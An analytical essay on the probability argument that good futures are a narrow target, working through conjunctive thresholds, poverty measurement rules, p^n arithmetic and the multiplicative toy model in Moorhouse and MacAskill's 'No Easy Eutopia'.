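# Meeting every minimum at once: the probability argument that good futures are a narrow target

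## Standards that require a minimum on every dimension, and the odds of meeting them

The narrow-target argument concerns how likely the long-run future is to be good. A future can go well in some respects and badly in others. For example, people may be free but miserable, or happy but few. Suppose that a future counts as good only if it meets a minimum in every respect that matters, and that each minimum has the same chance of being met, independent of the others. Then the chance of meeting them all falls quickly as the number of minimums grows. With ten minimums and a 90 percent chance of meeting each, the chance of meeting all ten is only about one in three.

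*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a recent version of this reasoning and argues that a near-best future is hard to reach. Earlier, political philosophers had defended lists of separate minimums, and economists measuring poverty had to decide how to classify people who meet nearly all of them.

A *dimension of value* is one respect in which a future can go well or badly, such as freedom, happiness or the treatment of digital beings (minds that run on computers). The *threshold* on a dimension is the minimum level that a standard requires. A standard is *conjunctive* if a future must reach every threshold to meet it, so that a surplus on one dimension cannot make up for a shortfall on another. An *acceptable future* is one that meets a stated conjunctive standard, so a future that is acceptable by a list of five thresholds may be unacceptable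 by a list of twenty.

### Ten capabilities, ten thresholds

The clearest example of a conjunctive standard is the theory of justice for nations in the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011). Nussbaum, like the economist Amartya Sen, asks what each person is able to do and to be. The answers are that person's capabilities, which are opportunities rather than outcomes. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Nussbaum holds that a life worthy of human dignity needs at least a threshold level of each of ten capabilities: life of a normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity, which covers free movement and safety from assault; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, the ability to form a view of the good and plan one's life by it; affiliation with others on terms of equal respect; a relation to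 other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

She requires that citizens stand above the threshold "in all ten of those areas". The capabilities differ in kind, so a nation cannot make up for a shortfall in one by supplying a great deal of another or by handing out money. She illustrates this with constitutional rights. If the state violates a citizen's religious freedom, he has a claim against it, however comfortable, well fed and secure he is otherwise. Meeting all ten thresholds is necessary for justice on this account but may not be sufficient, since the theory leaves open how a society should treat inequalities above them.

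Nussbaum leaves it largely to each nation to decide how high to set the thresholds, though she wants them to be "aspirational but not utopian", high enough that meeting them means something but still achievable with effort. This choice matters a great deal to the probability argument, because the odds of meeting every minimum depend on how demanding each one is. Ten undemanding minimums could be easy to satisfy in full.

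Nussbaum wants every person to be above the threshold for each of ten capabilities, which in a country of ten million people would make a hundred million separate conditions. For a calculation about futures, it is more natural to count each capability as one dimension, which a society passes if it secures that capability for everyone.

Nussbaum does not rank futures, and her theory is deliberately only a partial account of what makes a society good. Anyone who applies its structure to whole futures is extending the theory and needs to justify doing so. Sen also uses the idea of capability, but without a threshold or a fixed list, so someone can think that value has many separate dimensions without thinking that each needs a minimum.

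Other ways of combining dimensions let a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Adding scores does this at a constant rate. Multiplying them, as Forethought does in a toy model of the future's value, also allows some compensation, but a score near zero pulls the result towards zero whatever the others are. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which scores countries on health, education and income, has used both methods. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) records that the index took the ordinary average of its three dimensions until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean, here the cube root of their product. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) keep ordinary averaging for the two schooling measures within the education score, because it "allows perfect substitutability" between them. Benin scores 0.578 for the schooling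 children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling adults have had, which average 0.396; their geometric mean would be 0.351. Combining that 0.396 with 0.628 for health and 0.550 for income gives Benin an index of 0.515, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.525. If the standard were instead a minimum of 0.5 on each dimension, Benin would fail on education, and no improvement in health or income could change that.

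Mark Stein objects to this refusal to trade on utilitarian grounds, arguing that Nussbaum's thresholds would commit a society to spending enormous sums on people who would gain very little. A similar worry applies to futures, because a conjunctive standard puts a future that narrowly misses one of ten thresholds and does superbly on the other nine in the same class as one that misses all ten. Grouping them together is tolerable if the thresholds mark moral disasters, but much harder to defend if they mark levels that would merely be nice to reach.

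Some theorists keep the minimums but allow trade-offs above them. Keyun Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes this for an economy in which machines can do most cognitive work. Institutions may trade one dimension against another once all are above their floors, but not freely below them. An AI system counts as a net benefit only if, among other conditions, it breaches no floor for basic flourishing, agency, rights, distribution, safety or planetary limits. Because all six floors must still be met, the chance of meeting them is calculated in the same way as for Nussbaum's ten.

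### From the chain rule to p^n

The *joint probability* is the probability that a future meets all n thresholds together. To find it, write A1 for the event that the first dimension meets its threshold, A2 for the event that the second does, and so on. The probability of two events together is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given that the first has happened. Applying this repeatedly gives the chain rule:

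P(A1 and A2 and … and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × P(A3 given A1 and A2) × … × P(An given all the others)

The rule holds for any events and in any order. Suppose the chance is 0.9 that a future is free enough, 0.95 that a free future is also happy enough, and 0.8 that a free and happy future treats digital beings well enough. The joint probability is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68. This calculation does not assume that the three are independent. But a list of ten dimensions requires ten such numbers, most of them conditional on several successes at once, and nobody has good estimates of them.

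Dimensions are *independent* if learning that some met their thresholds does not change the probability that the others do. Each conditional probability in the chain then equals the unconditional one. Dependence is positive if success on some dimensions makes success on others more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely. Independence has to hold for whole groups of dimensions, not just for pairs. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these three events are independent: heads on the first, heads on the second, and a match between the two. But all three happen together with probability 1/4, rather than the 1/8 that independence of the whole group would give.

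If the n dimensions are independent, the probability of meeting every minimum is the product of the n separate probabilities. If each of these equals p, the *per-dimension odds* ("odds" here means probability), the product is p^n.

| Per-dimension odds (p) | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
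| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The joint probability declines geometrically because each new dimension reduces it by the same fraction. At p = 0.9, the first threshold lowers it by ten percentage points and the tenth by just under four. Although the losses get smaller, for any p below 1 a long enough list will bring the joint probability arbitrarily close to zero. Even at p = 0.99, 69 dimensions reduce it to about 50%.

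These probabilities are low even though a typical future meets most of the minimums. With ten dimensions at p = 0.9, a future meets nine thresholds on average. The most likely outcome is exactly one failure, with a probability of 0.39, slightly higher than the probability of meeting all ten. Most futures that fail the standard would therefore look rather good to someone who checked only a few dimensions, and could look good to most of the people living in them.

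Solving the formula for p shows how reliable each dimension has to be. For an even chance of meeting all n thresholds, p must equal the nth root of one half, which is 0.87 for five dimensions, 0.93 for ten and 0.993 for a hundred. The tolerable chance of failure on each dimension is then about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by n, so doubling the number of dimensions roughly halves it. For a 90 percent chance of overall success with ten dimensions, p must be about 0.99.

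The joint probability is an unreliable forecast because it changes so steeply with p, the chance of meeting each minimum. At twenty dimensions, moving p from 0.9 to 0.95 triples the joint probability, from 0.12 to 0.36. It is hard to imagine evidence that would fix the odds of adequate freedom, centuries from now, to within five percentage points. Given the assumptions, adding dimensions does lower the joint probability, but any particular figure for the chance of an acceptable future mostly reflects the value chosen for p.

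### One weak dimension

On any realistic list, the probability of meeting the minimum will differ from one dimension to the next. If the dimensions are independent, the probability of meeting every minimum is still the product of the separate probabilities, and p^n still equals that product if p is their geometric mean (the nth root of the product) rather than their ordinary average.

If the odds of meeting the minimum are 0.95 on each of nine dimensions and 0.1 on a tenth, and the dimensions are independent, the chance of meeting all ten minimums is 0.063. Raising the average odds, 0.865, to the tenth power gives 0.23, nearly four times too high, because the geometric mean of the ten is only about 0.76. Among all sets of odds with the same average, the set in which they are equal has the largest product. Under independence, estimating the average odds and raising it to the nth power therefore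 overstates the chance of meeting every minimum whenever the odds are uneven.

The weak dimension also limits the joint probability. Even if the other nine were certain, the joint probability would be only 0.1. This limit holds whether or not the dimensions are independent, since ten things cannot happen together more often than one of them happens. Disagreements about the probability of an acceptable future may therefore come down to a single dimension. Someone who requires that a future treat digital beings well enough, and thinks this very unlikely, can be optimistic about everything else and still conclude that an acceptable future is very unlikely.

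### How much depends on "every"

So far, a future has failed if it missed even one threshold. Suppose instead that it passes if it meets any nine of the ten, with p still 0.9. There are ten ways to miss exactly one, each with a probability of 0.9^9 × 0.1, and together they add 0.39 to the original 0.35, which raises the chance of passing to 0.74. If two misses are allowed, it rises to 0.93. Engineers also distinguish these cases. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, lists a "series model" for devices that fail when any part fails and a separate "R out of N model" for devices that need only some number of their parts.

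Allowing one miss helps less when the list is longer or the odds on each dimension are worse. The chance of meeting at least nineteen of twenty thresholds is 0.39 at p = 0.9, and the chance of meeting at least nine of ten is only 0.01 at p = 0.5. But if the number of permitted misses grows in proportion to the list, the geometric decline can disappear. If a future must meet 80 percent of its thresholds and p is 0.9, the chance is 0.92 for five dimensions, 0.93 for ten and 0.96 for twenty. It approaches certainty as the list grows, because the share of thresholds met settles close to 90 percent. (If the required share were above 90 percent, the chance would fall towards zero instead, though more slowly than if all were required.) Having many dimensions therefore makes acceptable futures rare only if the standard is also strict about how many may fail.

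Economists have faced this choice in measuring poverty. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2009) set a cutoff for each dimension of a person's life and then choose how many shortfalls make that person poor. Under the commonly used "union" rule, one shortfall is enough, so people escape poverty only by meeting every cutoff. Alkire and Foster consider this sensible if sufficiency in every dimension is truly essential for avoiding poverty. But when there are many dimensions, the rule often classifies most of a population as poor, including people many would not consider poor. The opposite rule counts people as poor only if they fall short on every dimension, so it excludes someone who is healthy but deprived in every other way.

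Their solution is a second cutoff, the number of shortfalls at which a person counts as poor. They cite a precedent in Mack and Lansley's 1985 book *Poor Britain*, which set this cutoff at three shortfalls out of 26. If people had an independent 90 percent chance of having each of 26 items, 6 percent would have all of them, and 51 percent would lack no more than two.

Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, applied both strict and relaxed rules to surveys that represent 5.2 billion people in 101 developing countries. Their ten indicators include child mortality, school attendance, flooring and cooking fuel. About 1.3 billion people, or 25 percent, fell short on none. Another billion fell short on exactly one, so requiring only nine of the ten would raise the passing share to about 44 percent. In 46 of the countries, the strict rule, which requires all ten, would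 class at least 90 percent of the population as poor. Fifteen countries lacked data on one or two indicators, so the 25 percent figure is probably slightly too high.

Some people were recorded as failing a threshold they had in fact met. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, 63 percent of people fell short on cooking fuel and on nothing else, but many of them cook with wood in houses with chimneys, which the survey did not ask about. Alkire and Robles also mention an actor who is underweight for a role and a clean earthen floor in a desert climate. Under a conjunctive standard, one such error is enough to classify someone as poor. If a person met all ten thresholds, but each measurement had a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly recording a failure, that person would be classified as poor 40 percent of the time. A philosopher who lists the dimensions of a good future runs a comparable risk, because including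 one item that does not really matter, or setting one threshold a little too high, would exclude futures that are good.

Measurement error is a reason for caution about strict rules in surveys, but it does not settle whether nine out of ten is good enough for a future. Counting treats the dimensions as interchangeable. A society that secured everything on Nussbaum's list except bodily integrity would pass a nine-out-of-ten test, but she would say that it had wronged its citizens. Alkire and Robles note that a designer who thinks one indicator is essential can give it enough weight that a shortfall there alone is decisive. With ten dimensions at p = 0.9, requiring two particular dimensions and at least seven of the other eight gives a probability of 0.66, much nearer to the relaxed rule than to the strict one. Defenders of a narrow target therefore need to show that many dimensions are indispensable,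 which is a stronger claim than that many dimensions matter.

If the ten kinds of shortfall in the survey were independent, the share of people with none would be the product of the ten separate pass rates, about 4 percent. The observed share is 25 percent, about six times higher, because shortfalls are concentrated in the same households and countries. These data can't establish whether freedom and happiness will go together in the distant future, but they do show how far off p^n can be when independence fails. The formula also assumes a fixed number of dimensions, although Nussbaum offers her ten as a proposal that others may contest. And it assumes that the odds on each dimension stay the same even as the list grows, and regardless of what people learn or do along the way.

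## The argument that a near-best future is hard to reach

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* contains an early version of the idea that success is harder than failure because so much has to go right. Book II describes moral virtue as a mean between excess and deficiency, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. But a moderate amount of fear or anger isn't enough. The feeling must also come at the right time, about the right things, toward the right people, for the right motive and in the right way. Someone who has good reason to be angry with his employer but shouts at his children is directing his anger at the wrong people. Aristotle concludes that there are many ways to fail and only one to succeed, so it is easy "to miss the mark" and difficult to hit it.

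Aristotle is writing about the character of individuals, and he assigns no probabilities. The number of ways to fail also doesn't determine how likely failure is. There are far more ways to misspell a word than to spell it correctly, but literate adults usually get it right because they don't choose letters at random. Aristotle would probably agree. Earlier in the book, he compares people who know what the good is to archers with a mark to aim at, and he thinks the habits people form in youth make all the difference to whether they become virtuous.

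In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues that a future shaped by very capable minds will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals those minds pursue preserve human values in detail, along with the standards by which people revise their values. To show how much can depend on a single value, he imagines minds that lack just one but have nearly all the others. A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not about real discoveries or friends, would produce only the feelings. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible.

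Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some blows would do this. This matters when calculating a probability, because the list of values that must all be preserved should include only those whose loss would ruin the future by itself. He describes three candidates but doesn't estimate how many such values there are.

He doesn't multiply probabilities either. In what appears to be his reply in the essay's comments on LessWrong, a discussion site, he denies that the argument is a chain of separate claims and compares hoping for a good outcome to holding a random lottery ticket: "big space, small target, poor aim". Another commenter rates how likely an evolved alien species is to share particular human traits (high for pleasure and pain, medium for a taste for novelty, low for a sense of humour) but never combines the ratings. A third objects that the thesis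 is not well defined until someone specifies which possible goals are being sampled. That objection is fair. We can calculate a lottery ticket's chance of winning because every number is equally likely, but nobody has a comparable distribution for the goals of future minds.

### Measuring a future against the best one

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* begins with a future in which humanity survives and becomes very rich, and most people get most of what they want for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future could still easily lose most of the value it might have had.

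A future's value is defined by comparing it with a gamble between a best feasible future and near-term extinction. Extinction has a value of 0, and a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. If having some other future for certain would be exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, that future has a value of 0.3. A *mostly-great future* has a value of at least 0.5, and a *eutopia*, or near-best future, has a value of at least 0.9.

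The method works for any moral view that ranks all such gambles consistently, but not for views on which some futures cannot be compared. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) adds that readers need not judge actions wholly by their results or believe in objective moral facts. Someone who doubts such facts exist can instead ask how close the future will come to what she would want after ideal reflection.

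On this measure, the thesis has a surprising implication. Suppose that a wonderful future is worth just under 0.5. A gamble with a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction is then better than a guarantee of that future, since the gamble's expected value is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this isn't intuitive. They also distinguish hoping for such a gamble from choosing it, which might be wrong because it imposes risk on other people.

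One participant in a forum discussion with Moorhouse points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be far better than today's world, with real joy and freedom. Falling short of a near-best future is therefore very different from missing one of Nussbaum's thresholds, which mark what a life of dignity requires. A society could secure all ten of her capabilities for everyone and still score close to zero on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale.

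### What could be wrong with a free and happy world

Their test case is a world they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures and communities to choose from. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Anyone who mainly wants people to live as they choose would probably call this world at least mostly great. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online forum summary of the essay, the authors admit that their own intuitions strongly favour a guarantee of this world over a 10 percent chance of a best-case future. That preference implies that this world is worth more than 0.1 of a best-case future, though it could still be worth less than 0.5. They conclude, however,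 that the intuition is mistaken.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue partly from history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see these things as wrong. They think the present is also a moral catastrophe, partly because of factory farming. They note that people with very different outlooks would agree that something is terribly wrong but disagree about what. An opponent of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, a socialist to extreme inequality, and a religious believer to the billions who follow the wrong faith. This is good evidence that a society can have a terrible flaw that most of its members overlook, but weaker evidence for a long list of thresholds, because removing one or two evils might satisfy each of these critics.

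The essay then lists thirteen kinds of mistake that people could still make in a world of abundance, and discusses four of them in detail.

One question is how many people there should be and how well off each should be, which is the subject of population ethics. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and subtracts value if it falls short. Suppose one future has ten billion lives with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, the second is five times better. With a critical level of 10, the first is very good and the second is worse than having no one at all. Whichever future a society chose, it would risk losing most of the value it could have achieved.

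The size of civilisation is a related problem. A galaxy of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system of them, but people who already exist would not benefit from the extra numbers, so they might never notice the loss if civilisation stayed small. The length of lives could matter too. If future society consists largely of digital beings that run happily for a single task and then stop, each life may contain too little wellbeing to reach the critical level.

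The treatment of digital beings could go wrong in opposite directions. If people own them as they now own software, these beings might be far worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer, so common-sense utopia, which has very little digital suffering, could still contain this mistake. Owning a being with moral status might be wrong in itself, even if the being enjoys its work. And if death is intrinsically bad, switching digital beings off could be a disaster on an enormous scale. But giving them full voting rights is risky too. Their population could grow much faster than the human one, so they would soon hold most of the votes, and on some moral views a future that human values no longer guide has lost almost everything worthwhile. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers could get this wrong because they have false moral beliefs or don't act on true ones.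 They might also persuade themselves that digital beings are mere tools because it is convenient, perhaps with the help of AI advisers whose training was biased.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience matters. Others add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and others still think that wellbeing is getting what one wants. The dispute makes little practical difference at present, because money, education and health tend to help people on any of these accounts. It might matter enormously for a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. If hedonism is true, a world of scholars, artists and close friends could waste resources that would have supported far more bliss. But a universe full of blissful "happiness machines" without autonomy or growth could contain almost nothing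 of value if hedonism is false.

Finally, people will have to decide who gets the resources beyond the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of settlement to claim nearly everything civilisation will ever be able to use, and those claims may be permanent if star systems are easy to defend. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, a very small number of people could end up with most of it. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive at the time, with little trade afterwards, would give vast amounts to people who have no use for them or would use them for harm. Some environmentalists, and some people whose main concern is preventing suffering, might think it best to leave other star systems untouched. On other views, that would give up most of the good the future could contain.

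The remaining nine mistakes get only a sentence or two each. They include tolerating too much suffering, banning the most valuable goods, filling the universe with near-identical lives, locking in values before anyone has reflected on them properly, and mishandling infinite amounts of value. Another, discounting the future, shows how large the losses could be. People who discount by 2 percent a year would accept a gain next year in return for a loss half as large in every year starting three centuries from now, even if the losses lasted a million years.

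Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answer on any of these issues, but they argue that often no option leads to a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. But disagreement between views does not show that the future will probably fail by the standards of any particular view. A convinced hedonist would think that inequality and a lack of diversity are not bad in themselves, so her list would have fewer than thirteen items.

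### Why one mistake might be enough

A list of possible mistakes makes mostly-great futures rare only if each mistake would lose much of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that each might, because value may be "multiplicative between a number of relatively independent factors". Total utilitarianism already works like this. It ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, which is the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation whose members feel nothing is worth nothing. On other views, happiness, autonomy and diversity might combine in the same way, and a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the value of the future is the product of several random scores between 0 and 1. If the multiplicative picture is right, they say, doing badly on any one issue is enough to lose most of the value.

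The essay compares a future with one serious flaw to a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. She is one problem away from an excellent life, but her wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to the best. The example is convincing because depression spoils the enjoyment of almost everything else. A shortage of diversity might not spoil happiness and freedom in the same way. The claim that all thirteen mistakes are like depression needs a separate argument for each mistake, and the essay argues this properly for only a few.

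Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain why eutopia seems closer than they believe it is. People often think that one more thing would make their lives nearly ideal, then raise their expectations once they get it. Similarly, people who got used to a common-sense utopia might start to see how much better it could be. This may well happen, but it is weak evidence about how good such a society would be, because people whose expectations always rise would be dissatisfied even in a world close to the best feasible one.

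### What "narrow" means

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. An expedition might succeed because the island is large and close, because the ship navigates well, or because the crew can send out smaller boats. *No Easy Eutopia* is only about the island's size and closeness. On a given moral view, the target is narrow if mostly-great futures are very unlikely, "say, <1%", on a probability distribution that assumes humanity survives. The distribution also assumes that people make no more serious effort than they do today to find out what would be best and bring it about because it is best, though they can still pursue wealth, comfort and whatever else they care about.

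The claim that the target is narrow does not imply that people will miss it. In the discussion below *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one of its authors says that someone could accept that there is no easy eutopia and still expect future people to aim for the target and hit it. In the sequel, which takes up that possibility, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is everywhere because people designed for it.

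The odds for each dimension must therefore be the odds of meeting its threshold without any special effort to find and promote what is best. History is evidence about these odds, because past societies probably made no more of this effort than people do now. But no past society had nearly as much wealth and knowledge as the future the essay describes, and greater wealth and knowledge might solve some moral problems even if nobody aims at the best outcome.

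### From the essay's claims to p^n

The following premises lead to the formula p^n, which does not appear in *No Easy Eutopia*. Only some of these premises come from Moorhouse and MacAskill.

1. The value of the future depends on how well it does on n dimensions, such as population, digital beings and wellbeing. The authors assert this, but give no figure for n and say that their list is far from exhaustive.
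2. Doing badly on any one dimension loses most of the achievable value. The authors assert this on the condition that value is multiplicative, which they find plausible.
3. Each dimension has a threshold below which a future counts as doing badly. The reader supplies this, since the toy model has scores but no cutoffs.
4. So a future is mostly great only if it meets every threshold. This follows from the two premises above.
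5. The dimensions are independent. The authors assert that they are "relatively independent", and assume full independence only in the toy model.
6. Each dimension has the same odds p of meeting its threshold, given survival and no more effort to promote the best than today. In the toy model, all the scores have the same distribution, so this holds for any shared threshold. For real dimensions, the reader supplies it.
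7. So the probability of a mostly-great future is at most p^n. It may be lower, because a future that barely meets every threshold could still have a value below 0.5.
8. With realistic numbers, p^n is below 1 percent, so the target is narrow. The reader supplies the numbers.

The last premise is demanding. If the thirteen kinds of mistake are the dimensions, p^n falls below 1 percent only if p is below about 0.70. At p = 0.9, the chance of avoiding all thirteen is 25 percent. That would be worrying, but the target wouldn't be narrow in the essay's sense, and getting below 1 percent would take 44 dimensions. A probability below 0.70 is not absurd for a question like population ethics, on which specialists disagree and most people have no view. But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate the probability for any of the thirteen, so the arithmetic can't show that the target is narrow without further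 evidence.

The paper also describes the factors as "relatively independent" where it introduces the multiplicative model but as "independent" in its conclusion, which is the stronger claim that the formula requires.

### One chance in ten

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who works for Forethought, states the conjunctive requirement more bluntly in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026). He says that to have a near-best future, people need to get right "the answer to every important moral question". Yet he thinks such a future has about a one in ten chance.

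They are that high because society might defer to superintelligent AI advisers, which should be better than people at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog is far from confident that this will happen. He observes that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm, and that people might not listen to an AI that told them eating meat was morally terrible. People might also settle space and make irreversible decisions about it before any AI can answer the crucial ethical questions.

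If there were thirteen such questions and the answers were independent, a one-in-ten chance of getting them all right would require about an 84 percent chance on each. But he doesn't treat the questions separately, because deferring to a good adviser could settle them all at once. Most of the 10 percent therefore seems to come from the chance that this happens. His estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it also allows for people who deliberately seek out the right answers, which the definition of a narrow target largely excludes. So one can consistently think that mostly-great futures make up less than 1 percent of futures without such an effort, and that humanity has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a near-best one.

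### Moral views on which few futures come close to the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not depend on p^n. They call a moral view *fussy* if few futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and *easygoing* if many do, and they argue that most plausible views are fussy. On some views, achievable value grows in proportion to resources without limit. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views even an ideal civilisation throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. A mostly-great future would have to use most of the available resources in very nearly the best way. Other views put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that value is again roughly proportional to resources. If the limit applies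 only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough for common-sense utopia to come close to it, whether the view is fussy depends largely on how it combines good and bad. If it applies the limit to each separately and then adds the results, one star system's worth of bad things among 10^22 good ones can be enough to prevent a mostly-great future. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it is probably easygoing. But then, if a future contained a million galaxies of bad things and just enough good to balance them, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn it from no better than extinction into a eutopia. They find this implausible, and add that such views may imply that extinction would be better than taking a small risk of a terrible future. This argument could hold even if the dimensions of value are strongly dependent or few. It overlaps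 slightly with the p^n argument, because one reason to expect the best uses of resources to be far better than the rest is that their value may itself be a product of many factors. But there is also more direct evidence for that expectation, such as a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

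## Multiplying scores compared with setting minimums

In the toy model in Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a future has a score between 0 and 1 on each of N dimensions. Its value is the product of those scores, with no minimum required on any dimension. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each score therefore averages 0.5, so the average value of a future is 0.5^N, which halves with each added dimension.

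For five dimensions, the essay gives an average value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. On the same assumptions, the median works out at 0.009, and nearly three quarters of futures are worth less than the average because a small number of very good ones raise it.

The essay also gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Most of the loss comes from the 0.03, since raising that score to 1 would bring the product to 0.71. The future would still lose nearly 30 percent of its value because of the other five scores, which average 0.93 and include none that looks like a serious mistake. A product can therefore be low because of one disaster or many small shortfalls, but a list of moderate minimums would detect only the disaster.

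### Why five passes are not enough

Suppose the minimum score on each of five dimensions is 0.5. The chance that a future meets all five minimums is 0.5^5, or 3.1 percent. The chance that the product of its scores exceeds 0.5 is only 0.075 percent, about forty times lower. If the product is above 0.5, every score must be too, since multiplying by a number below 1 makes the result smaller. But a future can meet every minimum and still have a low product, as five scores of 0.6 multiply to 0.08.

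The figure of 0.075 percent comes from taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If U is a uniform score, minus the natural logarithm of U is less than y exactly when U is greater than e^−y, and the chance of that is 1 − e^−y. This is the exponential distribution with an average of 1. *On Risk-Sensitive Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) proves the same result for compounded financial payoffs and uses the fact that the sum of n such variables follows an Erlang distribution, which is a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is the whole number n. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) reaches the equivalent formula for the density of the product by another route. If V is the product of N scores and x is minus the logarithm of some value v, then

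P(V > v) = 1 − v × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(N−1)/(N−1)!)

For five dimensions and v = 0.5, x is 0.693. The terms in the bracket are 1, 0.6931, 0.2402, 0.0555 and 0.0096, which add up to 1.9985. Half of that is 0.99925, and subtracting it from 1 leaves 0.00075.

The logarithms also show why a product requires higher scores as the list of dimensions grows. For the product to stay above 0.5, the total loss on the logarithmic scale must be less than 0.693, whether there are five dimensions or fifty. A score of 0.9 uses up 0.105 of that, so six such scores keep the product just above 0.5 and a seventh takes it just below. With twenty dimensions, scoring 0.96 on every one is not enough. Under a conjunctive standard with a fixed threshold, by contrast, adding a tenth minimum doesn't make the first nine any harder to meet.

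The chance of a product above 0.5 therefore falls faster than geometrically as dimensions are added. In the toy model, the Nth dimension multiplies that chance by roughly 0.69 divided by N, so the tenth makes it about 14 times smaller, whereas under p^n each new dimension multiplies the chance of success by the same p. With ten dimensions, one future in a thousand has every score above 0.5, but only four in a billion have a product above 0.5.

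Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the model with shapes. With two dimensions, the value of a future is the area of a rectangle with random sides, and with three it is the volume of a box. They note that such a box is much less than 50 percent likely to fill more than half of a cube with sides of length 1. The formula gives a 3.3 percent chance for the box, and a 15 percent chance that the rectangle fills more than half of a square with sides of length 1.

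### Half of the best feasible future

The essay requires a mostly-great future to have half the value of a best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile and may be far from a perfect score. This is a different standard from a product of 0.5. The table compares the two, using figures calculated from the model's assumptions rather than reported in the essay.

| Dimensions (N) | Every score above 0.5 | Product above 0.5 | Value at the 99.99th percentile | Mostly great (at least half that value) |
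|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 0.99 | 16% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.075% | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0000004% | 0.11 | 0.08% |

The percentile benchmark makes little difference with one or two dimensions but a large one with ten. In a ten-dimensional model, even a future at the 99.99th percentile loses almost 90 percent of the value of a perfect one. Its scores have a geometric mean of 0.80, and a geometric mean of 0.75 is enough for a future to be mostly great. The essay's conclusion from the multiplicative model, that a eutopia must do very well on essentially every issue, holds only when there are few dimensions. When there are many, even the best feasible future doesn't do very well on all of them.

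The share of futures that are mostly great can't fall below 0.01 percent, however many dimensions there are. By definition, one future in ten thousand is at least as good as the benchmark, and all of those futures count as mostly great because they are at least half as good as the benchmark. With twenty dimensions the share is about 0.03 percent, close to this minimum.

The choice of percentile matters too. The essay defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, but its toy model uses the same phrase for the 99.9th. With five dimensions, using the 99.9th percentile lowers the benchmark from 0.64 to 0.48 and raises the mostly-great share from 0.6 percent to 1.5 percent (1.6 percent without rounding the benchmark). The essay's illustrative cutoff for a fussy view is 1 percent, so the five-dimensional target counts as narrow only on the higher benchmark. With seven dimensions, the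 share is below 1 percent on both. The discrepancy doesn't damage the essay's general argument, since both five-dimensional shares are small and the cutoff is only an example, but the five-dimensional model can't establish on its own that the target is narrow.

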